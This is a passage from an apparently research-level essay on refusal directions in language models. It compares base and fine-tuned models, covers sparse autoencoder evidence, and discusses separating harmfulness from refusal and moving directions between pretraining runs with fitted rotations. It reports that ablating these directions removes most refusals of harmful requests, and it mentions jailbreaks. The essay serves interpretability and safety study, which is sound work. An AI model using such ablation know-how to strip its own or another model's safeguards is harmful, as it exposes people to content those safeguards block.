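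Common ancestry doesn't guarantee a shared coordinate system. Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math started from Qwen2.5 base models, but their developers continued pretraining on large amounts of code or mathematics. In Wang's comparison, the cosine similarity between their weights and the original base models' weights fell to between 0.53 and 0.75. Coordinates can also drift within a single pretraining run. McCann found that features learned at step 3,000 of a Pythia run failed on the same run's activations at step 143,000, though a rotation recovered much of the fit. If inherited coordinates explain the shared refusal directions, then directions should transfer best after light post-training and worse after heavy further training, even within one family.

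Weights are only indirect evidence about activations. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) compared the residual streams of base and chat models token by token on the same web text. Depending on the layer, 13% to 17% of tokens had a cosine similarity below 0.9, so most tokens kept very similar activations. The offset common to all residual stream vectors could keep the cosine high by itself, which makes this evidence a little weaker.

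### Testing many directions at once

A stricter test uses sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of directions from a model's activations. The encoder represents each activation with a few of the dictionary's many thousands of entries, called features, and the decoder adds up their directions to rebuild the activation. A dictionary trained on one model will rebuild another model's activations well only if the second model uses much the same coordinates. This tests thousands of directions together, most of them unrelated to safety, instead of a single refusal direction.

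Galichin and colleagues trained dictionaries on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Switching from web text to chat text within the base model increased the share of variation that the dictionary failed to reconstruct by about 5 percentage points. Switching from the base model to the chat model added only 2 or 3 more, so most of the loss came from the change of text. Qwen2.5 lost almost nothing in either step, which the researchers attribute to conversations in its pretraining data.

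Separate pretraining runs give a very different result. When McCann applied a dictionary from one Pythia run to another, it reconstructed activations in the middle and later layers less accurately than predicting their average would. After a single rotation, the same dictionary explained 85% to 99% of the variation, which suggests that the two runs had largely the same features in different coordinates.

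Other studies also suggest that fine-tuned models inherit much of the base model's coordinate system. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained a dictionary on the base model of GPT-4o and used it to study post-trained versions. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) trained joint dictionaries on a base model and a fine-tuned one, and found that most features were shared. The true overlap may be larger, since *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes how joint dictionaries can label a concept as unique to the chat model when both models have it.

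Good reconstruction is limited evidence, because a dictionary can explain much of the variation in data while recovering few of its true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested dictionaries on artificial data with known features. One type explained about two thirds of the variation but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 true features. A dictionary can also reconstruct most activations well but lose part of a particular direction. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a base-model dictionary reconstructed Gemma's refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.86, which rose to 0.98 after the dictionary was trained further on chat data.

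Galichin and colleagues looked for the 64 dictionary features in Gemma 2 2B that responded most strongly to harmful requests relative to harmless ones, first using the chat model's activations and then the base model's. Only five features appeared on both lists. They then combined each set to approximate the chat model's refusal direction, reaching a cosine of 0.51 with the chat set and 0.34 with the base set. The best combination of 64 random vectors in the model's 2,304 dimensions would reach only about 0.17, but the base direction was still not close enough to control refusal. Ablating the chat version cut the share of safe replies to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, whereas ablating the base version left it near 70%. Adding the chat version to harmless requests produced refusals about half the time, compared with less than 5% for the base version.

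The dictionary's directions work in both models, so Gemma 2 2B seems to have the coordinates for refusal before fine-tuning. But harmful requests mostly activate different features in the base model. Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning changes when existing features become active, which they call feature drift. The prompts differed slightly because the base model had no chat template, which could explain part of the mismatch. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in a study that did not involve refusal, *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*. They fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B for 29 steps, training only small add-on matrices equal to 0.37% of its parameters. The base dictionary reconstructed the new model's activations as well as the base model's, but the pattern of features active together had shifted by more than the difference between repeated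 runs.

### Small weight changes and new directions

A small change in the weights does not guarantee a small change in the refusal direction, because that direction is a small difference between two large vectors, the harmful and harmless mean activations. If *r* is the base model's direction and *r*′ is the fine-tuned model's, then *r*′ = *r* + *c*, where *c* is the change. Suppose the mean activations have length 100 and *r* has length 5. Fine-tuning moves the harmful mean by 3 units in a direction perpendicular to both means, and the harmless mean by 3 units the opposite way. Each mean keeps a cosine of 0.9996 with its old value. But *c* has length 6, longer than *r* itself, so the cosine between *r* and *r*′ is only 5/√(25 + 36) = 0.64.

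A simple weight change can add a new direction to the difference in means. Let *k* be a unit vector that harmful requests activate in a layer's input and harmless ones don't, and let *v* be a unit vector for the new direction. Suppose the layer's writing matrix changes from *B* to *B* + *vk*ᵀ. The added term has rank one, so it responds to one input direction and writes along one output direction. The layer now writes *v* into the stream on harmful requests, and the difference in means gains a multiple of *v*.

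This update barely changes the matrix as a whole, but the change in its output for *k* is as large as the original output. A square matrix with 4,096 columns, each of length about 1, has a size of about √4096 = 64. The added term has a size of 1, so the relative change is about 1/64, or 1.6%, close to what Wang measured in Qwen2.5 7B. The original matrix turns *k* into an output of length about 1, and the new term adds another output just as long. Smaller changes can have the same effect if many layers shift the output in the same direction. A rank-one update is a realistic example, since Chen and colleagues cite evidence that some reinforcement learning changes weights in nearly this way.

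This may be why Du and colleagues found that post-training changed the refusal direction in Llama 3.1 8B substantially but left its truthfulness direction much the same. Their forward-transfer results fit neither reading well. Adding the base model's refusal direction on harmless requests made a version with only SFT refuse 85% of them, but made the official Instruct model refuse only 8%. Ablating the direction barely lowered refusal of harmful requests in either model. The weak effect of adding it to the Instruct model counts against the idea that post-training merely strengthened the base direction. It also counts against the idea that inherited coordinates preserve every direction's effect. The inherited-coordinates reading can therefore only be true as a tendency, with exceptions where post-training has changed what the layers do with a direction. Refusal is a likely exception because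 post-training targets it deliberately.

Inherited coordinates also don't explain why the base model's activations for harmful and harmless requests separate along the refusal direction, which was one of the original findings. They can explain only why adding the direction has the same effect in both models. Fine-tuning could create a direction that has the same effect when added to the base model, even if the base model's activations for harmful and harmless requests don't differ along it.

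The gap between the base model's two groups, measured along the fine-tuned direction, is *r*·*r*′/|*r*′|, the length of *r* times the cosine between the two directions. In the example above, it is 5 × 0.64 = 3.2. Most of the gap survives because *r*′ still contains *r*. So Arditi and colleagues' projections show that pretraining produced some difference between the two kinds of request, and that the chat model's direction includes part of it. But fine-tuning could have attached refusal to a difference that previously had nothing to do with refusing.

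### A direct route to the word "Sorry"

Adding a direction could make a base model refuse even if that model had no refusal mechanism. The output matrix *V* contains one vector for each word, and a word's score is the dot product of its vector with the normalised residual stream. If *r* has a positive dot product with the vector for "Sorry", adding *r* raises that word's score. The residual stream carries *r* to the end of the network unless later layers cancel it, so in principle the score can rise without any contribution from those layers.

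The effect can be large because probabilities depend exponentially on scores. Raising one word's score by 5 multiplies its odds by *e*⁵, or about 148. A word with a probability of 0.1% would rise to about 13%, and a larger increase could make it the most likely first word. After "Sorry", the base model may produce a fluent refusal just by continuing as its training text usually does after an apology, even though nothing in the model linked the request to a reason for refusing.

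Backward transfer then needs only a similar output matrix in both models, and post-training changes this matrix very little. *What Broke & Why* found a relative change of 0.0005 in the output matrix after full reinforcement learning, less than half the change in the attention and MLP layers. The output matrix did not change at all in a second model, which was trained only through small add-on matrices. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* suggests that reinforcement learning acts partly by reshaping the output layer, but it bases this on the largest change to a single weight, which is weak evidence of how much the whole matrix changed.

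McCann ran the closest thing to a direct test, although it didn't involve refusal. McCann trained several copies of a tiny transformer to track nested brackets, with the same fixed input and output matrices but different random weights in between. A direction for nesting depth, which one of the shared output matrices reads directly, worked almost as well in another copy. A direction for an internal signal that no output matrix reads did not transfer properly. In Pythia, where separate runs share no output weights, none of the three directions McCann tried transferred cleanly.

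The direct route would also explain why adding Vicuna's direction made LLaMA 1 refuse, even though ablating that direction left LLaMA 1's own refusals in place. It also fits how these experiments count refusals, because both Kissane and colleagues and Du and colleagues looked for stock phrases at the start of the reply. But refusal directions usually come from the middle of the network, so later layers can transform them. Some of those layers may turn a general signal for apologising or declining into words, and a base model could learn this from customer service emails as easily as from an assistant's refusals. To separate these possibilities, researchers could remove from *r* everything that the output matrix maps to apologetic words and test whether the rest still makes the base model refuse.

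Ablation has the same problem. If *r* points partly towards "Sorry", removing it at every layer lowers that word's score, whatever led the model to apologise. Refusals may therefore have nearly disappeared in Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 because ablation blocked the choice of opening words, which would leave open how the models recognised the requests. This direct effect on word scores can't explain why the base models in Kissane and colleagues' study refused far more harmful requests than harmless ones before any intervention. Something learned in pretraining must distinguish the two kinds of request and make an apology more likely after harmful ones.

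## Whether the measured direction tracks refusal or harmful content

A language model can represent a request as harmful without being about to refuse it. Text about making bombs differs from text about baking cakes, and a model trained to predict text will represent that difference even if it never declines a request. In a fine-tuned model, the standard contrast between harmful and harmless requests mixes this difference with refusal, because the two sets differ both in content and in whether the model declines them. In a base model, they differ mostly in content, because the model declines far fewer requests. The directions measured in the two models could therefore be similar only because both reflect harmful content.

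### A two-axis example

Suppose that axis 1 of a toy model represents harmful content and axis 2 represents refusal. In the base model, harmful requests average (4, 0) and harmless ones (0, 0), so the difference is (4, 0). Fine-tuning teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, and their average moves to (4, 3). The difference is now (4, 3), which has length 5. The cosine similarity between the two differences is:

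(4 × 4 + 0 × 3) / (4 × 5) = 0.80

In a model with 4,096 coordinates, a cosine similarity of 0.80 would be about 51 standard deviations above chance, even though the base model in this example has no refusal component. Projections are just as misleading. The unit vector along the fine-tuned direction is (0.8, 0.6), so the base model's harmful requests project to 3.2 and its harmless ones to 0. The two sets of requests separate clearly along the "refusal direction", as they did when Arditi and colleagues projected real base models' activations.

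Removing axis 1 leaves (0, 3) in the fine-tuned model and (0, 0) in the base model. In a real base model, the remainder would be mostly noise, and its cosine with the fine-tuned remainder would be near zero. Suppose instead that the base model used the refusal axis at half strength, making its difference (4, 1.5). The cosine before removal would be 0.96, not much higher than 0.80. After removal, the remainders would be (0, 1.5) and (0, 3), with a cosine of 1. Only the comparison after removal clearly distinguishes a base model with a refusal component from one without.

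In practice, nobody knows axis 1 in advance. To estimate it, researchers need requests for which content and decision come apart, such as harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. In the toy fine-tuned model, the four possible groups have these averages:

| | Answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless** | (0, 0) | (0, 3) |
| **Harmful** | (4, 0) | (4, 3) |

Comparing harmful and harmless prompts that received the same response gives the content axis, and comparing refused and answered prompts with the same kind of content gives the refusal axis. The standard contrast compares refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones, so content and refusal vary together. Some researchers enforce this by filtering the prompts. Joad and colleagues, for example, computed each direction from non-compliant prompts that the model had refused and benign prompts that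 it had answered. This filtering excludes cases where the model behaved unusually, which are the cases that could separate content from refusal.

### Separate directions for harmfulness and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used all four groups to study instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. These models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the prompt lacks the template tokens that normally follow the user's instruction, so the decision to refuse seems to form, at least in some cases, while the model processes those tokens. The researchers recorded activations at the last token of the instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, including the template.

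At each position, they found the centre of the activations for refused harmful requests and the centre for answered harmless ones. They then checked which centre was closer to the activations for harmful requests that the model answered and for harmless requests that it refused. At the end of the instruction, both groups were closer to the centre that matched their content, harmful or harmless. At the end of the prompt, both were closer to the centre that matched the model's decision to refuse or answer.

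Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction from the difference in means at the end of the instruction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone could not show that the directions do different things.

To separate the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, the researchers told the model to answer "Certainly" if a user's request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. The model normally answers "No" for a harmless request, such as one about making a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The researchers concluded that the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement of a request, while the refusal direction mostly triggers refusing words without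 changing that judgement.

The first half of that conclusion is better supported. The experiment shows that the two directions have different effects, but not that harm judgements stay the same when the model is steered along the refusal direction. "No" is a refusal word, so the refusal direction could produce it whatever the model's judgement. In the researchers' slides, adding the refusal direction also changes the answer about a bomb-making request from "Certainly" to "No", which is hard to interpret as an unchanged judgement. One of the researchers accepted a related point in an online discussion of the paper, saying that the direction may shallowly elicit refusal tokens instead of a decision to decline.

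Other results suggest that the harmfulness signal can persist when refusal does not. Some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusal training) lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness signal in Qwen2, and it correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier. Further fine-tuning to make the models accept harmful requests also had little effect on the harmfulness signal. *HARC* (2026) treats the two signals as separable enough to need a training method that couples them.

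If training can change refusal while barely affecting how a model represents harm, then harmful content is a likely candidate for what base and fine-tuned models share. Zhao and colleagues studied no base models, so they did not test this. Their cosine of 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2 also counts against the content explanation. At that cosine, the harmfulness direction accounts for only about 1% of the refusal direction's squared length, so harmful content should contribute little to any separation along the refusal direction in that model. However, the two directions come from different token positions, and a model can represent the same content along different directions at different positions. A better estimate of harmful content's contribution would come from comparing harmful and harmless requests that the model answered, at the same position as the refusal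 direction.

### Refusals that involve no harmful content

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm, such as missing information or a task they cannot perform. If a direction computed from these refusals resembles the one computed from harmful requests, harmful content cannot explain the resemblance.

Joad and colleagues compared the directions for eleven kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B and found that their overlap varied widely. The directions for hate speech and for help with crimes had a cosine similarity of 0.92. A general safety direction had a cosine similarity of 0.30 with the direction for unsupported tasks, such as transcribing audio, and 0.13 with the direction for incomplete questions.

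The typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 are weak evidence of a shared refusal component, because most of the directions are computed by subtracting the average for the same benign prompts. If the averages for two kinds of refused prompt and for the benign prompts are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The two directions that start at the benign corner then meet at 60 degrees, which gives a cosine of 0.5 even though the two kinds of refused prompt are no closer to each other than to the benign prompts.

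Ablation gives better evidence. After Joad and colleagues ablated a safety direction in Gemma, the model refused almost no requests in the safety categories, but it still refused 34% to 45% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable, beyond its abilities or addressed to it as if it were human. Much of the refusal outside the safety categories therefore depended on the safety direction, but a substantial part did not.

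The researchers also checked whether their directions reflected only the topics of the prompts. They rewrote prompts to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal, recomputed the directions and steered the model with them. In the clearest case, responses that cited the model's limited abilities rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewritings had small effects of the expected kind, and two had none. So the directions partly reflect the reason for refusing as well as the topic, although the evidence is uneven.

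Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, controlled the wording more tightly. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts that share a topic and a sentence structure. Each set has two target prompts. One asks for something the model cannot know, for example because its subject is fictional, and the other asks for something the model should not provide, such as a private person's details. The other two prompts are controls, which change the targets minimally to make the first answerable and the second harmless. The researchers kept only sets in which all six of their models refused both targets and answered both controls.

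For each kind of refusal, they averaged the difference between the target prompts and their controls. The knowledge and safety directions had cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most. Because each direction has its own controls, subtracting a shared control cannot explain this overlap. However, these are the highest values across all layers, and the edits that turned target prompts into controls may have something in common, since answerable questions and harmless ones are both more ordinary than the prompts they replace.

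The researchers also report that 92% to 95% of each direction's length projects onto their common direction. This adds no evidence beyond the cosines, because two unit vectors with a cosine of *c* each have a projection of √((1 + *c*)/2) on the line halfway between them. Their classifier results are more informative. A classifier trained to distinguish refused from answered safety prompts was 80% to 86% accurate on the knowledge prompts, but one trained on the knowledge prompts was only 58% to 63% accurate on the safety prompts, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Two refusal directions can therefore have a cosine of 0.7 or more without being interchangeable.

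Son and colleagues also applied the output matrix to the common direction in the final layer. The direction raised the scores of words such as "sorry" and "regret" and lowered those of "yes" and "sure". So the overlap may consist partly of a push towards apologetic words, at least in that layer.

All six models had received instruction tuning, so the study doesn't show whether base models have the same overlap. Running its prompts on a base model could help answer that. If the base model declined the unanswerable questions and the resulting direction resembled the chat model's safety direction, harmful content could not explain the resemblance. The test would need to confirm that the base model declines, because it may invent an answer instead.

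One experiment did find a signal in a base model that is unrelated to harmful content. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find features in Gemma 2's base model that become active when a prompt names an unfamiliar person, film or place. In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, strengthening the main unknown-entity feature made the model decline almost every question. Editing the chat model's weights so it could no longer write along that feature's direction greatly reduced refusals.

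This is forward transfer, but in the base model the direction represents unfamiliarity, not refusal. The chat model learned to treat unfamiliarity as a reason to decline. Harmfulness may work the same way, with pretraining producing a representation of harmful content and fine-tuning connecting it to refusal. If so, a direction can exist before post-training and control refusal afterwards even if the base model never refused.

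### The last token of the instruction

A direction computed from harmful and harmless requests may not represent harm, as *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* warns. The study gave models from 75 pretraining runs the same safety training. Following Zhao and colleagues, it computed a harm direction at the last token of each instruction, then projected other prompts onto that direction and measured how much of the variation depended only on which token ended the prompt.

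In 71 of the 75 runs, the final token explained 97% to 99% of the variation, so the harm direction mostly separated prompts by how they ended. The likely cause is that 84% of the harmful instructions ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. In the other four runs, the final token explained only 3% to 5%, and the researchers do not know what the direction represented.

For example, suppose that ending in a word raises one coordinate by 10 and harmful content raises another by 2. The first coordinate then averages 8.4 for the harmful instructions and 1.9 for the harmless ones, a difference of 6.5. The measured direction is (6.5, 2), which has a cosine of 0.96 with the axis for endings, so harmful content contributes little to it.

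Projections that depend on a prompt's final token can make separate models look almost identical. When the final token explained the projections in two runs on the same data, the runs' projections correlated at 0.99. Without a control for final tokens, this would look like strong evidence that both models represent harmfulness in the same way. Subtracting from each projection the average for prompts with the same ending lowered the correlation to 0.74 in most data recipes. This is similar to the value for refusal directions, so the models did agree about something besides endings.

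Refusal directions contained the same cue to a lesser degree. At layer 13 and the last token of the prompt, the instruction's final token explained 19% to 57% of the variation in refusal projections. To see whether this mattered for behaviour, the researchers compared pairs of models from separate runs. For each prompt, they correlated the difference in the models' projections with the difference in their refusal rates. The correlation was 0.575, and 0.580 after they removed the effect of the final token from both measurements. For harm directions, the same correlation never exceeded 0.14.

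They also checked whether the refusal direction only anticipated the opening words of the response. Applying the output matrix directly at layer 13 gave a score for refusal words, but this score had a correlation of only 0.35. Controlling for it lowered the correlation for the refusal projections from 0.575 to 0.53. In these fine-tuned models, the refusal direction therefore reflects something about refusing beyond how a prompt ends or a direct push towards "Sorry".

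The harmful instructions came from collections that Arditi and colleagues released, so their comparison of base and chat models may contain the same punctuation cue. The risk is greater for base models that receive plain requests, because without a template the last token of the request is also the last token of the input. The cue is less likely to explain the results of Zhao and colleagues, since a punctuation direction would hardly make a model answer "Certainly" when asked whether a cake is harmful. It could still have contributed to the low cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2 if their instructions had a similar imbalance in punctuation.

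The simplest precaution is to end every request the same way, but other differences in wording need their own checks. For example, *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, which tracks such directions through the training of OLMo 3 7B, tests for shared vocabulary by having a language model reword the prompts without changing their meaning.

### How prompt format changes the similarity

The choice of token position can make the same two models look similar or different. Suppose content dominates at the end of the request, where the base model's difference is (4, 0) and the fine-tuned model's is (4, 0.5). The cosine is 0.99. Suppose also that at the end of the template, where the fine-tuned model computes whether to refuse, the differences are (1, 0) and (1, 3), which gives a cosine of 0.32. A researcher who reported only one value would conclude that fine-tuning left the direction intact if it was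 the first, or replaced the direction if it was the second.

Comparisons between base and chat models often use different token positions, because a plain request has no template tokens. Adding the template makes the positions match, but a base model that never saw it in training may not gather information about the request at those tokens. The similarity between the two models' directions could then be low even if both models refuse in the same way.

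A template can also raise the similarity by changing the base model's behaviour, much as a description of a polite assistant made Pythia 12B refuse far more often. A direction measured with that description would probably reflect refusal more than one measured without it. That refusal is real, but it depends on a prompt that has the model continue an assistant's side of a conversation. *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?* found that even adding neutral instructions made models refuse fewer harmful requests, with some evidence in Qwen3 1.7B that the instructions also shifted the geometry of refusal.

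Template tokens can dominate a comparison because they appear in every prompt. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* fitted rotations between models from separate runs, and about half of the tokens it used belonged to the template. For one group of models, refusal directions had cosines of 0.92 to 0.96 after the rotation. The same procedure without the template tokens gave cosines of 0.12 to 0.30.

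Selecting the best direction for each model adds another mismatch. In the same study, the best directions for four models fine-tuned from one base model with different random seeds came from three different template positions. If close copies vary this much, a low cosine between a base model and a chat model may partly reflect where each direction was extracted. Researchers can reduce this problem by using the same prompts in both models and reporting the cosine at every layer and position, instead of comparing one selected direction from each.

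### Why ablation still needs an explanation

If the measured directions represent harmful content, that can explain why they are similar and why the projections separate, but it does not by itself explain why ablation nearly ended refusal in the base versions of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2. Ablating such directions should have reduced refusal only if the base models' refusals depended on harmful content.

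The content explanation therefore works only if the base model refuses *because* it represents the request as harmful. The two-axis example shows how this could happen. Suppose that the base model has nothing on axis 2 but apologises whenever axis 1 exceeds 2. A harmful request at (4, 0) triggers an apology. Ablating the fine-tuned direction, (0.8, 0.6), gives:

(4, 0) − 3.2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.44, −1.92)

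Axis 1 is now below the threshold and the apology disappears, although the base model never had a separate refusal component.

Under this account, much of the pretrained-refusal reading would be correct. The base model would already refuse harmful requests, and the chat model's direction would overlap with the signal that causes those refusals. But fine-tuning could still have produced the chat model's distinct refusal component, axis 2 in the example. Some evidence suggests that refusal can depend on content in this way, since adding the harmfulness direction made Zhao and colleagues' chat models refuse harmless requests. We don't know whether base models work similarly, and the weak ablation results in LLaMA 1 and Llama 3.1 8B suggest that not all of them do.

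A direct test would split the fine-tuned model's refusal direction into a part along the content axis and a remainder, then ablate each in the base model. If the base model's refusals depend only on content, removing the content part should stop them and removing the remainder should have little effect. If the base model already uses a separate refusal component, removing the remainder should stop the refusals while the model still classifies the requests as harmful. Researchers could check this classification with a question like Zhao and colleagues', reversing the meaning of the two answers in half of the trials so that a general shift towards "No" would not be mistaken for a classification.

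Base models are well suited to one step of this test. Those in Kissane and colleagues' study refused about half of the harmful requests, so there are plenty of refused and answered harmful requests to compare. The refused ones may be more harmful than the answered ones, however, which would bring content back into the contrast. Another option is to keep the request the same and change only the description of the speaker, from a polite assistant to a henchman, for example. Write *h* for the average activation under each combination of request and speaker. The refusal component would then be:

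[*h*(harmful, assistant) − *h*(harmful, henchman)] − [*h*(harmless, assistant) − *h*(harmless, henchman)]

The second bracket removes the general effect of changing the speaker. If the base model has a separate refusal component, the result should resemble the remainder of the fine-tuned direction, and ablating that result should lower refusal. The subtraction would not remove everything unrelated to refusal, because a henchman may also talk about harmful subjects differently from an assistant. Repeating the test with several pairs of speakers would show whether the result depends on which speakers are used.

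## Controls with models from separate pretraining runs

The early studies, including the one by Kissane and colleagues, moved refusal directions between a base model and a modified copy of it, so shared ancestry could explain every successful transfer. Researchers can control for this by testing a refusal direction in a model from a different pretraining run. Chi-Wei Chang and colleagues did this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, using models with the same architecture, pretraining data and safety training.

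### Three runs with the same safety training

Their main experiments on refusal directions used twelve fine-tuned models, four from each of three base models that share a data recipe. The base models have one billion parameters each and come from DataDecide, a public collection that includes several pretraining runs for each of 25 recipes. The pretraining seeds set the initial weights and the order of the text, while the post-training seeds changed only the order of the training examples. All twelve models learned to refuse from the same examples. Any two are either siblings, made from one base model, or come from separate pretraining runs.

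The pretraining run strongly affects which requests a model refuses. In a larger set of 150 models, Chang and colleagues measured how often each model refused each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. After correction for sampling noise, these rates had an average correlation of 0.984 between siblings, 0.811 between separate runs on the same data, and 0.779 between models with different pretraining data. The researchers also repeated one pretraining run twice with the same initial weights and data order. Models from the repeats and the original run correlated at only 0.844, because small numerical differences between GPUs made the runs diverge. Siblings mainly share one set of trained weights, which the same seed and dataset do not reproduce.

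This isn't necessarily evidence that refusal begins in pretraining, because a base model that never refuses could influence the models fine-tuned from it just as much through how it represents requests. If the base model from one run represents a disguised request for a weapon much like an ordinary question, safety training may not generalise to that request, though it might with a base model from another run.

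The researchers computed a refusal direction for each of the twelve models from 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions. Before any ablation, the models failed to refuse 26% of plain harmful requests on average. After the researchers ablated each model's own direction, the models failed to refuse 94%. Ablating random directions in three of the models changed the rate by at most 2.5 percentage points.

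At a fixed layer and token position, siblings' refusal directions had a mean cosine similarity of 0.947. For models from separate pretraining runs, the mean was −0.021, and no pair exceeded 0.046 in absolute value. If the vectors have 2,048 coordinates, which is typical for models of this size, cosine similarities between random vectors would have a standard deviation of 0.022, so the directions from separate runs are about as similar as random vectors. The same refusal training produced nearly the same vector each time it started from one base model, and an apparently unrelated vector when it started from another.

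### Fitting a rotation between two runs

Perpendicular refusal directions can still do the same job, because separate runs use different internal coordinates. To test this, Chang and colleagues converted each direction before using it in another run's model. They ran both models on the same prompts and looked for the rotation that best turned one model's activations into the other's. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem:

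choose *R* to minimise Σ |*R* *x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ|², subject to *R*ᵀ*R* = identity

Here *x*ᵢ is the activation in the donor, the model that supplies the direction, and *y*ᵢ is the activation in the target at the same token of the same prompt. The researchers first subtract each model's average activation. The condition makes *R* orthogonal, so it cannot stretch vectors. The fitted *R* also applies to directions, so the donor's refusal direction *r* becomes *Rr* in the target. For the rotated toy model described earlier, the fit would recover the quarter turn exactly.

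The restriction to rotations comes from *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026). Bosco and Srinivasan had also tried a less constrained linear map, but it could send even a random direction to one whose cosine with the target's refusal direction was up to 0.515. A map that can stretch and compress can turn many different inputs towards the directions of greatest variation in the target. A rotation keeps perpendicular directions perpendicular, so it cannot send them all to the same direction.

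### Ablating another model's direction

Chang and colleagues gave each of the twelve models a direction from a model in another run and ablated it. They scored the result by its relative rise, which compares the increase in non-refusal with the increase from ablating the target's own direction:

relative rise = (rate with the other direction − rate before) / (rate with own direction − rate before)

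A value of 0 means that ablating the other direction had no effect, and 1 means that it removed refusal as fully as ablating the model's own. For example, one model failed to refuse 23.4% of plain harmful requests before ablation of its own direction and 95.4% after, a rise of 72 points. Ablating a rotated direction from another run instead raised the rate by 56.7 points, to about 80%, so the relative rise was 56.7/72, or 0.79.

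| Direction ablated in the target | Mean relative rise | Range over twelve targets |
|---|---|---|
| From a sibling, without rotation | 1.007 | 0.810 to 1.264 |
| From a separate run, without rotation | 0.003 | −0.018 to 0.025 |
| From a separate run, rotated | 0.903 | 0.427 to 1.200 |
| From a separate run, with a rotation fitted on mismatched prompts | 0.043 | −0.117 to 0.289 |

Values above 1 occur mostly where the target's own direction worked less well than usual. For the last row, the researchers fitted the rotation to activations from different prompts in the two models, and the result shows that an arbitrary rotation is not enough. Results on jailbreak prompts followed the same order. The rate of non-refusal was 49% before ablation, 48% after ablating an unrotated direction from another run, and 94% after ablating a rotated one.

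In the first two rows, the donors had learned from the same safety examples, but their directions worked without conversion only in models made from the same base model as the donor. This comparison, which the early transfer studies lacked, shows that whether an unconverted direction works depends on shared ancestry.

### What the rotation may have learned from the prompts

The success of rotated directions is harder to interpret, because a rotation can turn any single direction into any other, and both studies fitted their rotations on harmful and harmless prompts. This weakens Bosco and Srinivasan's argument that a rotation cannot create a direction, so the two models must share the representation if the converted direction works.

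Suppose the donor's activations for harmful and harmless requests differ by (3, 4) because it refuses the harmful ones, while the target's differ by (5, 0) only because of the requests' content. If the prompts vary in no other way, the best rotation sends (3, 4) to (5, 0). The cosine after rotation is 1, although one direction represents refusal and the other content.

In a real model, *R* also has to match other variation in the prompts, but the difference between harmful and harmless requests still influences the fit. Since rotation doesn't change lengths, minimising the squared distances is the same as maximising the sum of the dot products (*R* *x*ᵢ)·*y*ᵢ. If half of the *N* pairs are harmful and half are harmless, the class averages contribute (*N*/4)(*R* *r*)·*r*′ to this sum, where *r* and *r*′ are the two models' differences in means. The fit therefore improves whenever *R* aligns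 *r* more closely with *r*′.

The mismatched rotation does not rule this out. If harmful prompts are paired with harmless ones, the mismatch removes the link between the two class differences along with every other correspondence. A better control would shuffle prompts only within each class, which would preserve the difference between harmful and harmless requests but remove the other correspondences. It would show how much of the transfer comes from the class difference alone.

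Template tokens add to the doubt. They supplied about half of the pairs that Chang and colleagues used, and when the fit used only the request text, the refusal directions aligned poorly for the models made from one of the base models. The template tokens may simply give the fit fixed points that both models process in the same way. But the selected refusal directions also lie at these tokens. Since the tokens don't vary between prompts, much of the variation there must reflect the request and perhaps the decision to refuse it.

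Better alignment did not reliably produce a larger effect. In three targets, rotated directions with a cosine of only about 0.5 to any of the target's candidate refusal directions gave relative rises of 0.90 to 1.20. In three others, cosines above 0.9 gave rises of only 0.59 to 0.79. A ceiling could explain the first group, because a partly aligned direction may already remove nearly all refusals, but it cannot explain the second. Chang and colleagues conclude that a rotation can carry a working direction between runs, without showing that it is the direction the target uses. This is plausible if models have many refusal directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues found.

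Another of their experiments transfers a single number per prompt between models, so it doesn't require fitting a rotation. For each jailbreak prompt, the researchers measured how far one model's activation lay along its own refusal direction, compared with that model's average. They then took a model from a separate run and shifted its activation to the corresponding value along that second model's own refusal direction. In the first three pairs of models, this raised the correlation between the two models' refusal patterns from 0.80–0.84 to about 0.90. Over twelve pairs, it closed 49% of the gap between models from separate runs and siblings. Assigning the values to the wrong prompts made the models less alike than they were before the shift.

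So the projections contain comparable information about refusal even though the vectors are perpendicular. This is better evidence of a shared role than the rotated ablations, because no fitted map could have created the match. However, Chang and colleagues extracted and tested all their refusal directions in fine-tuned models that had been trained to refuse, so neither experiment shows what the base models could do.

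### Transfer between seeds, sizes and architectures

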